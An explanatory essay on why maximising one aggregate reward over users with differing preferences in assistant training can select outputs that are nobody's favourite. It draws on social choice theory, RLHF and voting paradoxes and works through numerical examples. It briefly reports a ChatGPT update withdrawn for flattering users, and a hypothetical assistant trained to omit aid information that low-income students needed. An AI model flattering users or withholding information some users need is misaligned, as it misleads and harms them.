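# Why maximising an aggregate reward across different users can maximise no individual's utility

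## Users, utilities and a single reward to maximise

An aggregate reward gives each option open to a group a single score that combines how much every member values it. Maximising the reward means choosing the option with the highest score and giving it to everyone, even though it can be an option that no member would have picked for themselves. Economists and philosophers study such rules in welfare economics and in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. Companies that build AI assistants also apply such a rule, often without calling it one, when they train a model on one score that represents many people's preferences.

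Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an assistant what compound interest is. Ana wants two sentences, while Ben wants the formula, a worked example and a word on what happens over thirty years. The assistant has to send them both the same text, and it can choose a short, medium or long draft. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, starts from much the same disagreement, between users who like concise definitions and users who want detail, and notes that neither side is wrong about quality. Sending everyone one text is a simplification, since real assistants can follow a user's instructions about length, but a product still needs a default. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a 2025 post about a ChatGPT update withdrawn because it flattered users, OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million people using the product each week "a single default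 can't capture every preference".

### The vocabulary

A *user* is a person, or a group of people with the same tastes, whose preferences count in the decision. Ana is a user, and so is "everyone who wants two sentences". An *output* is one of the options, here the three drafts. A *utility* is a number for how good an output is for one user. On a scale from 0 to 10, Ana's utilities are 10 for the short draft, 8 for the medium one and 2 for the long one, and Ben's are 2, 8 and 10 in the same order. A user's *favourite* is the output with the highest utility for that user, so Ana's is the short draft and Ben's is the long one.

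The usual aggregate reward is a *weighted sum*. Each user i gets a weight wᵢ, and the score of an output y is

W(y) = w₁u₁(y) + w₂u₂(y) + … + wₙuₙ(y).

With a weight of one half each, the short answer scores 6, the medium answer 8 and the long answer 6. If four fifths of users resemble Ana and the weights match those proportions, the scores become 8.4, 8.0 and 3.6, and the short answer has the highest. The *argmax* of a function is the point where it is highest. With equal weights, the maximum of W is 8 and its argmax, the *aggregate optimum*, is the medium answer. The medium answer is also a *compromise*, an output that is nobody's favourite but that several users rate fairly high.

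One output *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good for every user and better for at least one. Suppose a fourth draft adds an arithmetic error to the medium answer, and both users rate it 6. The medium answer dominates it. Neither the short nor the long answer dominates the medium one, because the short answer is worse for Ben and the long one is worse for Ana.

A *lottery* picks an output at random with fixed probabilities. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose between the short and the long answer, Ana and Ben each have an expected utility of 6, which is less than the 8 they would each get if it always gave the medium answer. Language models normally sample their answers, so a model's *policy*, its probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt, is a lottery.

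The best-known argument for adding utilities, rather than multiplying them or looking only at the worst-off user, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify an additive reward for language models. Each user's preferences over lotteries must fit the expected-utility form, in which a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. The group's preferences must fit that form too, and must treat users symmetrically. If every user is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must also be indifferent. Under these conditions, the sum of utilities is the only possible rule, apart from harmless shifts and rescalings of the total. Anyone who rejects the sum must therefore reject at least one of the conditions, as some people do.

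### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers aren't given users' utilities, such as Ana's 10, 8 and 2. People struggle to score an answer, but they can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from these comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the usual approach with OpenAI's InstructGPT.

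They fine-tuned a language model, GPT-3, on answers written by hired labelers. Labelers then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team used these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. They then trained the language model to produce outputs for which the reward model returns a high number.

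The fitting step needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from a simple idea: each output has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

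Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance and a lead of two points about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

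A policy that chased the score without restraint would drift into odd text that happens to score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Ouyang's team did the same with their fine-tuned model as the reference. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and β sets how much that distance costs. In the ideal case the best policy has a closed form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give in their survey: take each output's probability under the reference model, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one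 of them leads by a single point. With β at 1 the trained model gives the better-scoring answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.2 it does so more than 99% of the time. So a weak penalty pushes the policy towards the argmax of the learned reward, and a small lead in the score can decide what nearly everyone receives.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* mentions reward signals "from a variety of sources". Training still relies heavily on preference data for style and tone, where no checker exists. Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DPO still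 has the aggregation problem, because it contains an implicit reward and no theory of whose preferences count.

### Where the users drop out

Each comparison used in training consists of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. Many datasets omit who made the choice. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2, a widely known public dataset, provides averaged scores without annotator identities, and that few datasets keep several individual labels for each item. Even if a dataset identified every annotator, the reward model would not receive that information, because its only inputs are the prompt and the output. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for information that affects the judgements but is not available to the model trained on them.

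Suppose Ana and Ben each compare all three pairs of drafts and always choose the one with the higher utility. Ana prefers short to medium, medium to long and short to long, and Ben has the opposite preference each time. Every pair splits one to one, so the best fit gives all three drafts the same score. Two indifferent people tossing coins would, on average, produce the same even split. The data therefore don't show that both users rate the medium draft at 8. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned scores rank outputs by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative (the Borda score), which need not match the ranking by total utility.

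Halpern and colleagues write that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable when a question has a right answer, since if two people disagree about a sum, at least one has made a mistake. But Ana and Ben disagree without either being mistaken, and it is hard to tell from real data how much of the disagreement is like theirs. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one labeler each, to save money, so most disagreements could not show up in the data. *Whose Gold?* finds that in MultiPref, a dataset with two expert labels per item, the two experts disagree 50.1% of the time.

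The labelers were also not the users. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted. The paper describes the result as alignment with a specific group under specific instructions, and adds that no training could align a system with everyone's preferences at once.

Recovering the labelers' identities would help, but it would not be enough. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that even perfect knowledge of each labeler's preferences leaves open how to combine them into one reward. Ana's and Ben's utilities were known from the start, and the assistant still had to choose a draft.

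### Three claims about the winning output

People who object to aggregate rewards tend to claim that the aggregate optimum is nobody's favourite, that it leaves some users badly off, or that it is Pareto-dominated. Each claim needs different evidence. The table compares the compound-interest question with a second one, about a change in tenancy law. In the second, Ana is at a letting agent's counter and needs a yes or no, while Ben is drafting a legal letter. A medium-length answer takes Ana too long to read and lacks the detail Ben needs.

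| Question | Whose utility | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound interest | Ana | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| | Ben | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| | Total | 12 | **16** | 12 |
| Tenancy law | Ana | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| | Ben | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| | Total | **11** | 6 | 10 |

The medium answer wins on compound interest, where it is nobody's favourite but leaves nobody badly off. The short answer, Ana's favourite, wins on tenancy law but leaves Ben with 1 out of 10. Both problems can occur together. If Carla, who reads little English, joins them and rates the compound-interest drafts 2, 1 and 1, the totals become 14, 17 and 13. The medium answer still wins, although it is nobody's favourite and Carla gets almost no use from it.

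Gârbacea conflates two complaints about aggregated training: that it ends up "fully satisfying no one" and that it fails minorities. In the paper's own numerical example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers, 40% prefer careful caveats, and training on the pooled data favours directness. The majority gets what it prefers, so the example supports only the complaint about minorities.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case with higher stakes. A company trains an admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of them well-off students who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who depended on the information lose a great deal. Maximising the sum of utilities would lead to the same choice only if the total gains exceeded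 the total losses. If 80% of users gain 1 point each from the omission and the other 20% lose 3 points each, average utility rises by 0.2, so leaving the grant out is better by this measure. If the 20% lose 5 points each, the average falls by 0.2, so mentioning it is better. In both cases, the comparisons split 80 to 20 in favour of leaving it out.

Being Pareto dominated is a much more serious flaw than being nobody's favourite. An output that is worse for every user than some alternative is certainly nobody's favourite, which may be why people confuse the two ideas. But an output can be nobody's favourite without being dominated, as the medium answer on compound interest shows. A weighted sum in which every user has a positive weight can never select a dominated output, because the dominating output's term is at least as large for every user and larger for at least one, so its total is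 higher. When a trained system does settle on a dominated output, the fault lies in how the aggregate was estimated or maximised, and Halpern and colleagues report proofs that reward models of limited flexibility can make this mistake. Dominance also depends on which options are available. If the assistant could send Ana the short answer and Ben the long one, that pair would give 10 to each and dominate sending both the medium answer.

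When an output maximises no individual's utility, each user would get more utility from some other output, but the shortfall can be small or large. In the compound interest example, the medium answer gives Ana and Ben a utility of 8 each, 2 short of the 10 their favourite answers would give. The short answer would reduce Ana's shortfall to zero but raise Ben's to 8. Because the utilities of the users' favourite answers are fixed, the output with the highest total utility always has the smallest total shortfall. Here the medium answer's total shortfall is 4, compared with 8 for either of the others.

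Claiming that a user gets nothing requires a baseline, such as receiving no answer. The zero on a utility scale does not supply one. Adding 5 to each of Ana's utilities makes her look better off but changes neither her favourite answer nor the winner. Getting one's favourite answer also doesn't guarantee high utility, since the short answer would have maximised Carla's utility at only 2 out of 10.

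## The smallest cases in which the winner is nobody's favourite

The compound-interest question had two users and three outputs, which is the smallest case in which a sum of utilities can select an output that is nobody's favourite. With one user, the sum is just that user's utility, so the output with the highest sum is the user's favourite. With two outputs, X and Y, the winner is always at least one user's favourite, however many users there are. If X were nobody's favourite, every user would get more utility from Y. Y would then Pareto-dominate X and have a higher weighted sum for any positive weights, so X couldn't win.

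Any other rule that never selects a dominated output has the same limit, because there must be at least three outputs for one to be nobody's favourite without being worse for everyone than another.

### Two users and three outputs

Each user's utilities can be scaled so that their favourite output is worth 1 and their least preferred is worth 0. For outputs A, C and B, let the first user's utilities be (1, c, 0) and the second user's be (0, c, 1), where c is between 0 and 1. The totals are 1, 2c and 1, so C wins exactly when c exceeds 1/2. Ana and Ben fit this pattern with c = 0.75. Subtracting 2 from all their compound-interest utilities and dividing by 8 turns Ana's 10, 8 and 2 into 1, 0.75 and 0, and leaves the order of the totals unchanged.

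| c | Total for A | Total for C | Total for B | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | **1.8** | 1 | C |
| 0.6 | 1 | **1.2** | 1 | C |
| 0.4 | **1** | 0.8 | **1** | A and B tie |

If C gives each user 0.9, both fall 0.1 short of their best result. If it gives each user 0.6, both fall 0.4 short, but C still wins, because switching to A would raise the first user's utility by 0.4 and lower the second's by 0.6. If C gives each user only 0.4, the same switch would raise the first user's utility by 0.6 and lower the second's by 0.4, so A has the higher total.

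Neither A nor B dominates C in any row, even when c is 0.4. But a coin toss between A and B gives both users an expected utility of 0.5, which is better than C for both when c is 0.4 and worse for both when c is 0.6.

Each user's ranking is the same in all three rows: A, C, B for the first user and B, C, A for the second. The rankings alone therefore don't determine whether C has the highest total.

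In *Efficient compromising*, Börgers and Postl (2009) study this structure using the example of a couple choosing a restaurant. One partner prefers Italian to English and English to Chinese, and the other has the opposite order. Each partner has a private value for the English restaurant, t₁ for the first and t₂ for the second, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Börgers and Postl call the English restaurant the compromise because both partners rank it second, however little they like it.

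The values measure willingness to take risks rather than willingness to pay, since spouses rarely pay each other to settle such disagreements. A value of 0.6 means the partner finds the English restaurant exactly as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of their favourite and a 40% chance of their last choice.

The paper calls a choice efficient if it maximises the weighted sum of the two utilities. With equal weights, the couple should pick the compromise whenever t₁ + t₂ is greater than 1 and never when it is less than 1. The paper proves, however, that no rule that always does this gives both partners a reason to report their values honestly. If both values equal c, the condition for picking the compromise is again c > 1/2. But one enthusiastic partner can be enough. If t₁ is 0.95 and t₂ is 0.1, the compromise wins with a total of 1.05, even though the second partner finds it barely better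 than their last choice.

When the first partner has the larger weight, λ, and the second has 1 − λ, the compromise has to beat the first partner's favourite. The condition is then

λt₁ + (1 − λ)t₂ > λ,

which reduces to c > λ if both values equal c. The weights can stand for the sizes of two groups of users. A compromise worth 0.9 to everyone then stays ahead until one group makes up more than 90% of users, while a compromise worth 0.6 loses once a group passes 60%.

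These conditions are not especially hard to meet. If t₁ and t₂ are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the compromise has the highest aggregate reward in half of all cases when the weights are equal. That share falls to a third when λ is 0.6 and to an eighth when λ is 0.8.

### Outputs built from features

An output can also be nobody's favourite because it combines features that different users asked for. Suppose an answer about compound interest can include any of three features: a table, a worked example and a list of sources. If Y marks a feature that is present and N one that is absent, there are eight possible answers, from YYY to NNN. The favourites of three users are YYN, YNY and NYY, so each user wants two of the features and would rather do without the third. Let a user's utility be the number of features whose presence or absence matches their wishes.

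| Output | User who wants YYN | User who wants YNY | User who wants NYY | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 2 | 2 | 2 | **6** |
| YYN | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| YNY | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| NYY | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| NNN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The three answers with a single extra each total 4. YYY wins with 6, although no user asked for all three extras. Two of the three users want each extra, so including it adds 2 to the total and leaving it out adds only 1.

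Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, examine the same pattern in referendums and in elections for several offices. The paradox occurs when the combination that wins the separate votes is the one that the fewest voters chose in full, or ties for the fewest. Brams and colleagues show that separate majority votes maximise a sum, even though nobody adds up utilities in a referendum. If each ballot gives every combination one point for each matching choice and takes away one point for each mismatch, the combination that wins the separate votes always has the most points. Settling an output feature by feature, by majority, therefore maximises a total in which every feature counts equally for every user.

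In the three-user example, NNN and the three answers with a single extra have no supporters either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a larger case from the same work, in which the winner is the only combination that nobody supports. Of 13 voters, three choose YNN, three NYN and three NNY, while YYN, YNY, NYY and YYY get one vote each. N wins all three questions by 7 votes to 6, so the result is NNN, and the voter who chose YYY loses on every question. NNN matches 21 of the 39 votes on individual questions, one more than the runners-up.

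Brams and colleagues analysed ballots from about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who faced 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. Not one of them voted for the winning side on all 28. One reason is that 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, so more than 99% of these were bound to get no votes. Another is that anyone who left a question blank could not match the winning combination. The most common choices were to leave all 28 blank (1.75% of voters) and to vote no on all 28 (1.72%).

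Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot make a better test, since they allow only eight combinations. Voters decided each measure separately, and the winning combination was YNY (yes on the first and third, no on the second). Fewer than 6% of voters had chosen it, which put it fifth. YYY had 26% and NNN 25%, so about half the voters wanted all of the bonds or none of them. The ballots don't show how those voters felt about the mixture, which may have been an acceptable second choice for many.

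The paradox needs at least three features if all features count equally. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) explains why with a counting argument. Suppose there are two features, and more than half of the users want Y on the first and more than half want Y on the second. Two groups that each contain more than half of the users must share a member, and that person wants YY. With three features, any two majorities still overlap, but no user has to belong to all three, and in the example above none does.

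Two features are enough if users care about them unequally. Suppose one user wants YN and another wants NY. Each gives a weight of 0.9 to the feature they want included and 0.1 to the feature they want left out. YY then gives each user a utility of 0.9. YN gives the first user 1 and the second 0, NY does the reverse, and NN gives each user 0.1. These utilities match those of A, B and C in the earlier example with c at 0.9, plus a poor fourth output.

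A similar count works for any number of features. If nobody wants the winning combination, every user disagrees with it on at least one feature, so the minorities on the separate features must add up to at least 100% of the users. With k features, the average minority is then at least 1/k. The majorities can therefore average at most two thirds with three features, but about 96% with 28. Being no user's first choice is thus weaker evidence of disagreement when an output has more features.

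The winner often differs only slightly from each user's favourite. Suppose four users want NYYY, YNYY, YYNY and YYYN. YYYY wins every feature by three to one and matches each user's wishes on three of the four features. The winner can also be further from every user's favourite. Scarsini (1998), in *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, showed that all the combinations sufficiently close to the winner can also have no support. Suppose five features are arranged in a circle and each of five users wants a different run of three neighbouring ones. Three users want each feature, so YYYYY wins with a total of 15 matches, against 13 for any user's favourite. Each user gets two unwanted features, and no user wanted a combination with four features either.

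Brams and colleagues also describe a case with 11 voters and four questions that is much worse for some voters. Two voters choose each of YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY, and three choose NNNN. Y wins every question by 6 votes to 5. Nobody chose the resulting combination, YYYY, which is the opposite of NNNN, the most popular choice. Eight voters get three of their four wishes and the other three get none. YYYY still matches more of the individual votes than NNNN does, 24 against 20.

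An answer can be nobody's favourite without being unpopular with the majority. In the example with three users, no other answer would defeat YYY in a direct vote. It beats YYN by 2 to 1, because two users get two matches from YYY and only one from YYN. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example of the opposite. Five voters want YNN, NYN, NNY, YYY and YYY. Y wins each issue by 3 to 2, so the result is YYY, the favourite of two voters. But the other three each agree with it on only one issue, and in a direct vote they would defeat it with NNN.

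This second problem, known as Anscombe's paradox, can't occur if the majorities on the separate issues average at least three quarters. Baharav and colleagues extend that older result to voters who give the issues different weights. The winner can still be nobody's favourite when the condition holds, as it was for the four users who each disagreed on one feature, where all four majorities were exactly three quarters.

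All these examples assume that a feature is worth the same to a user whatever the rest of the output contains. Suppose instead that the three users who each want two extras find an answer with all three far too long, and rank YYY last. If they vote on the features separately, in line with their favourites, Y still wins each vote by 2 to 1, so they get the worst of the eight answers for every one of them. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, identify this danger when some voters' preferences on one issue depend on the outcome of another. Maximising the sum of the users' actual utilities would never select YYY here; the mistake comes from adding up features as though they were independent. Grandi gives a version with a budget, in which three people each stay within it by approving two items out of three, but a majority approves each item and the group can't afford all three.

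### Rules that count rankings

Many rules use only the order in which users rank the outputs. For these, the smallest case in which the winner is nobody's favourite depends on the rule. The table gives the fewest users and outputs with which such an output can win without a tie, when every user ranks all the outputs and ranks no two equally.

| Rule | Users | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 2 | 3 |
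| Borda | 2 | 4 |
| Majority winner over every rival | 3 | 4 |
| Plurality | never | never |

*Plurality* counts only first places and selects the output with the most, so the winner is always somebody's favourite. In the case of A, C and B, it gives one vote each to A and B and none to C, whether c is 0.4 or 0.9.

The *Borda rule* gives an output one point each time a user ranks another output below it. With three outputs, a user's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Dividing an output's total points by the number of users times the number of other outputs gives the Borda score that Siththaranjan and colleagues found in reward models trained on pooled comparisons.

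Suppose n users rank three outputs, A, B and C, and nobody ranks C first. C gets at most one point from each user, or n points in total. The users give out 3n points, so A and B together get at least 2n. At least one of them therefore has n points or more, and C can at best tie for first place. A tie requires every user to rank C second and exactly half of them to rank A first.

A fourth output changes this. Let one user rank the outputs A, C, D, B and the other B, C, D, A.

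| Output | Points from the first user | Points from the second user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | **4** |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |

C now wins, although nobody ranks it first. Including D decides the result, even though D could never be a sensible choice because both users prefer C. Without D, the other three outputs would tie with two points each.

This happens because Borda points work like evenly spaced utilities. With three outputs, the middle one always counts as halfway between best and worst. That is equivalent to c = 1/2, where the sum has a three-way tie. Adding D below C raises C to two thirds of the way up. The users' actual utilities may not be evenly spaced. If each user's utilities, from first place to last, are 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, then A and B have a total utility of 1 each and C has 0.8, but C still wins on Borda points. Borda points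 can also undervalue C. With three outputs and c = 0.9, C is far ahead in total utility but only ties on Borda points.

A *majority winner*, also called a Condorcet winner, is an output that beats every other output in a head-to-head vote among users. With three outputs, the majority winner is always somebody's favourite, by the same argument that ruled out two features. If C beats both A and B, more than half of the users rank C above A and more than half rank C above B. These two groups must share at least one user, who ranks C first.

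With four outputs C needs three majorities, and again no user has to belong to all of them. Suppose that three users have these rankings:

- A, C, B, D
- B, C, D, A
- D, C, A, B

Every user ranks C second, and C defeats A, B and D by 2 votes to 1 each time. Brams and colleagues give an example of the same form, with three voters and four alternatives. C also wins under Borda, with six points to four for each of the others. Under plurality, C comes last with no votes, while A, B and D have one each. Two users would be too few for a majority winner of this kind, because C would need both votes in every contest and would then be both users' favourite.

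Neither a Borda winner nor a majority winner can be worse for everyone than another output. If all users preferred some other output to C, that output would have more Borda points than C and would defeat it in a direct vote. But a series of majority votes in which the loser of each drops out can choose an output that is worse for everyone than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the rankings B, D, C, A; A, B, D, C; and C, A, B, D. A first defeats B, then C defeats A, and finally D defeats C, each time by 2 votes to 1. D wins, although nobody ranks it first and all three users prefer B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no output defeats all the others and the order of the votes decides the outcome.

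## General conditions under which the best total is no one's best

A weighted sum, unlike a count of rankings, depends on how much each user gains or loses, so the conditions for its winner to be nobody's favourite are inequalities between amounts of utility. Suppose there are n users and a finite list of outputs. Each user i has a positive weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one, so the aggregate reward W(y) is a weighted average of the users' utilities from output y. Let Mᵢ be the utility user i gets from their favourite output.

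### Beating every favourite

Replacing an output A with a compromise C raises the aggregate reward exactly when

w₁(u₁(C) − u₁(A)) + … + wₙ(uₙ(C) − uₙ(A)) > 0.

Switching from A to C raises the weighted total when the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. Every user whose favourite is A loses from the switch, because C is nobody's favourite.

If C passes this test against every output that is a user's favourite, none of those favourites can have the highest total. The aggregate optimum is then nobody's favourite, although it may be another compromise with a higher total than C. If C fails against even one favourite, C is not the optimum. When each user has a single favourite, the test takes at most n comparisons, however long the list of outputs is.

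The table shows each user's gain or loss, weighted equally, when the assistant switches to the medium answer. Carla, who reads little English, is included only in the compound-interest question.

| Question | Switch to medium from | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound interest | Short | −2 | +6 | −1 | **+3** |
| | Long | +6 | −2 | 0 | **+4** |
| Tenancy law | Short | −7 | +2 | – | **−5** |
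| | Long | +3 | −7 | – | **−4** |

On compound interest, replacing the short answer with the medium one leaves Ana and Carla worse off, and they would outvote Ben. The total still rises because Ben gains twice as much as they lose together. On tenancy law, each switch takes 7 points from one user and gives the other only 2 or 3.

### The average of the maxima and the maximum of the average

No output can give user i more than Mᵢ, so W(y) can never exceed w₁M₁ + … + wₙMₙ. That is true of the aggregate optimum as well, and therefore

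maximum of W(y) ≤ w₁M₁ + … + wₙMₙ.

The maximum of the average is at most the average of the maxima. The two are equal only if a single output gives every user their maximum Mᵢ, which makes it a favourite of every user. If any user with positive weight gets less than their maximum, the average falls below the average of the maxima, because no other user can exceed their own maximum to make up for it. If some weights were zero, the users with those weights could prefer other outputs without making the two unequal.

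The gap between the two sides is the average shortfall at the optimum. For Ana and Ben's question about compound interest, it is 10 − 8 = 2.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) presents the inequality as a game. A player picks one of two responses, a user is then drawn at random, and the player scores a point if the user prefers that response. Suppose 51% of users always prefer one response and 49% always prefer the other. The best fixed choice scores 0.51 on average, while a player who sees the user before choosing scores 1. The difference of 0.49 is what the system could gain from personalisation.

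For two responses, *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) gives an exact formula. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers the first response. The gap is

average of |z − ½| − |average of z − ½|.

The paper derives the inequality from the convexity of max(z, 1 − z) and concludes that the gap typically grows with disagreement. But users can differ a good deal without creating a gap. If one user has z = 0.6 and another z = 0.9, the formula gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, because the same response is the better choice for both. Changing the 0.6 to 0.4 puts the two users on opposite sides of one half, and the gap becomes 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10.

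If the optimum is nobody's favourite, every user has a shortfall, so the gap must be positive. But a positive gap doesn't guarantee that the optimum is nobody's favourite. In the 51-to-49 case, the gap is close to half a point, yet the winner is the favourite of 51% of users. When there are only two outputs, the winner must be somebody's favourite.

An optimum is nobody's favourite when every user's shortfall is above zero. A large gap doesn't show this either, because the gap is only the average shortfall. On tenancy law, the average of Ana's and Ben's maxima is 10 and the best average is 5.5, so the gap is 4.5, more than twice the gap on compound interest. But the winner on tenancy law is Ana's favourite, with a shortfall of 0 for her and 9 for Ben. On compound interest, each has a shortfall of 2, so the winner is neither's favourite.

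### Which weights can select a compromise

Return to A, C and B, which give two users the utilities (1, 0), (c, c) and (0, 1). If one user has weight λ and the other has 1 − λ, the totals are λ for A, c for C and 1 − λ for B. C wins when

1 − c < λ < c.

When c is 0.6, any λ between 0.4 and 0.6 selects C. When c is 0.4, selecting C would require λ to be both above 0.6 and below 0.4, so no weights select it, even though neither A nor B dominates it.

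The obstacle is the coin toss between A and B, which dominates C when c is 0.4. In general, if some lottery Pareto-dominates an output, no positive weights can make that output optimal. To prove this, suppose a lottery picks outputs y₁ to yₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, and that it gives every user at least as much expected utility as C and at least one user more. Multiply each user's expected utility by that user's weight and add the results. The sum is

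p₁W(y₁) + … + pₖW(yₖ),

and it is greater than W(C). But this sum is an average of the totals W(y₁) to W(yₖ), and an average can exceed W(C) only if at least one of the numbers in it does. So the lottery contains an output with a higher total than C.

The converse also holds for a finite list. If no lottery dominates an output, some set of strictly positive weights makes that output optimal, possibly in a tie. *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (Becker, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) states both directions for committee elections, and choosing a single output is equivalent to electing a committee with one seat. The paper credits the harder direction to results by Geoffrion (1968) and Isermann (1974).

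A drawing makes it plausible for two users. Each output is a point, with one user's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The lotteries fill in the polygon whose corners are outputs. An output that no lottery dominates lies on the upper-right edge of this polygon, where a downward-sloping straight line can touch the polygon without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives the weights. When c is 0.4, C lies inside the edge that joins A to B, so no such line can touch it. If c is raised to 0.6, C becomes a corner, and lines with a range of slopes can touch it.

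Linear programming can find the weights, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. Anyone can then check the weights by adding up totals. Becker and colleagues also value the weights because they indicate how much influence a choice implicitly gives each voter.

In the paper's example, two voters have utilities of 1, 3, 0 and 1, 0, 3 for three candidates. These are the utilities for C, A and B when c is one third, multiplied by 3.

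A result from Becker and colleagues gives a reason to reject an output that a lottery dominates, even if nobody intends to run the lottery. They replace every candidate with r identical copies and multiply the number of seats by r. A committee stays Pareto-optimal for every r exactly when no lottery dominates it. With one seat, making copies amounts to letting the same choice come up r times. If c is 0.4 and the question comes up twice, sending C both times gives each user 0.8 in total, while sending A once and B once gives each user 1. Both users therefore prefer the second plan, which involves no randomness.

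As the number of opposed users grows, a compromise can win while being worth less to each of them. Suppose each of n users has a favourite worth 1 to that user and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise C is worth c to all of them. If the users' weights sum to 1, C's total is c and each favourite's total is its user's weight. The largest weight is at least 1/n, so C can win outright for some weights exactly when c is greater than 1/n, and it wins most easily when the weights are equal. With equal weights, three users are enough to make C the winner at c = 0.4. With ten equally weighted users, an output worth 0.11 to each beats every favourite, although each user gets 0.89 less than their favourite would give them.

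### Why a dominated output never wins

The proof about lotteries also covers ordinary Pareto dominance, because a lottery can put all its probability on one output. So, as in the compound-interest example, maximising a sum of utilities with positive weights never selects a dominated output, whatever the shape of the utilities and however many outputs there are.

The guarantee fails when someone's weight is zero. If Ben's weight is zero, an output that gives Ana 10 and Ben 2 ties with one that gives Ana 10 and Ben 5, and the rule may pick either. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) resolve such ties by maximising again among the tied outcomes with new weights, and they require the last set of weights to be positive for everyone. They prove that such procedures reach every Pareto-optimal outcome and no others when the set of attainable utilities is closed and convex.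 Allowing lotteries over a finite list of outputs makes the set convex.

A trained model usually gets only close to the maximum, and an output that is close can still be dominated. Suppose W(C) is within ε of the maximum and another output, D, dominates C. The users' weighted gains from switching to D are all zero or more and add up to at most ε, so user i can gain at most ε/wᵢ. A small error in maximising the sum can therefore mean a large avoidable loss for someone with little weight in it. A user with half the weight could be missing 2ε, while a user with 1% of the weight could be missing 100ε.

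### How the shape of the utilities decides

Suppose two users have ideal points at 0 and 10 on some scale, such as the length of an answer, and the assistant can choose 0, 5 or 10. Let each user's loss be d^p, where d is the distance between the output and their ideal point. Utility is minus the loss, so the output with the lowest total loss has the highest total utility.

| p | Total loss at 0 | Total loss at 5 | Total loss at 10 | Winner |
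|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | **50** | 100 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Three-way tie |
| 0.5 | **3.16** | 4.47 | **3.16** | 0 and 10 tie |

The middle output has a better total than either user's ideal point when 2 × 5ᵖ is less than 10ᵖ, which simplifies to 2 < 2ᵖ, or p > 1. Moving from 0 to 5 takes one user five steps away from their ideal point and brings the other five steps closer. When p is 2, each step away from an ideal point reduces utility more than the one before, so the first user loses 25 and the second gains 75. When p is 0.5, each step reduces utility less than the one before, so the first user loses 2.24 and the second gains only 0.93.

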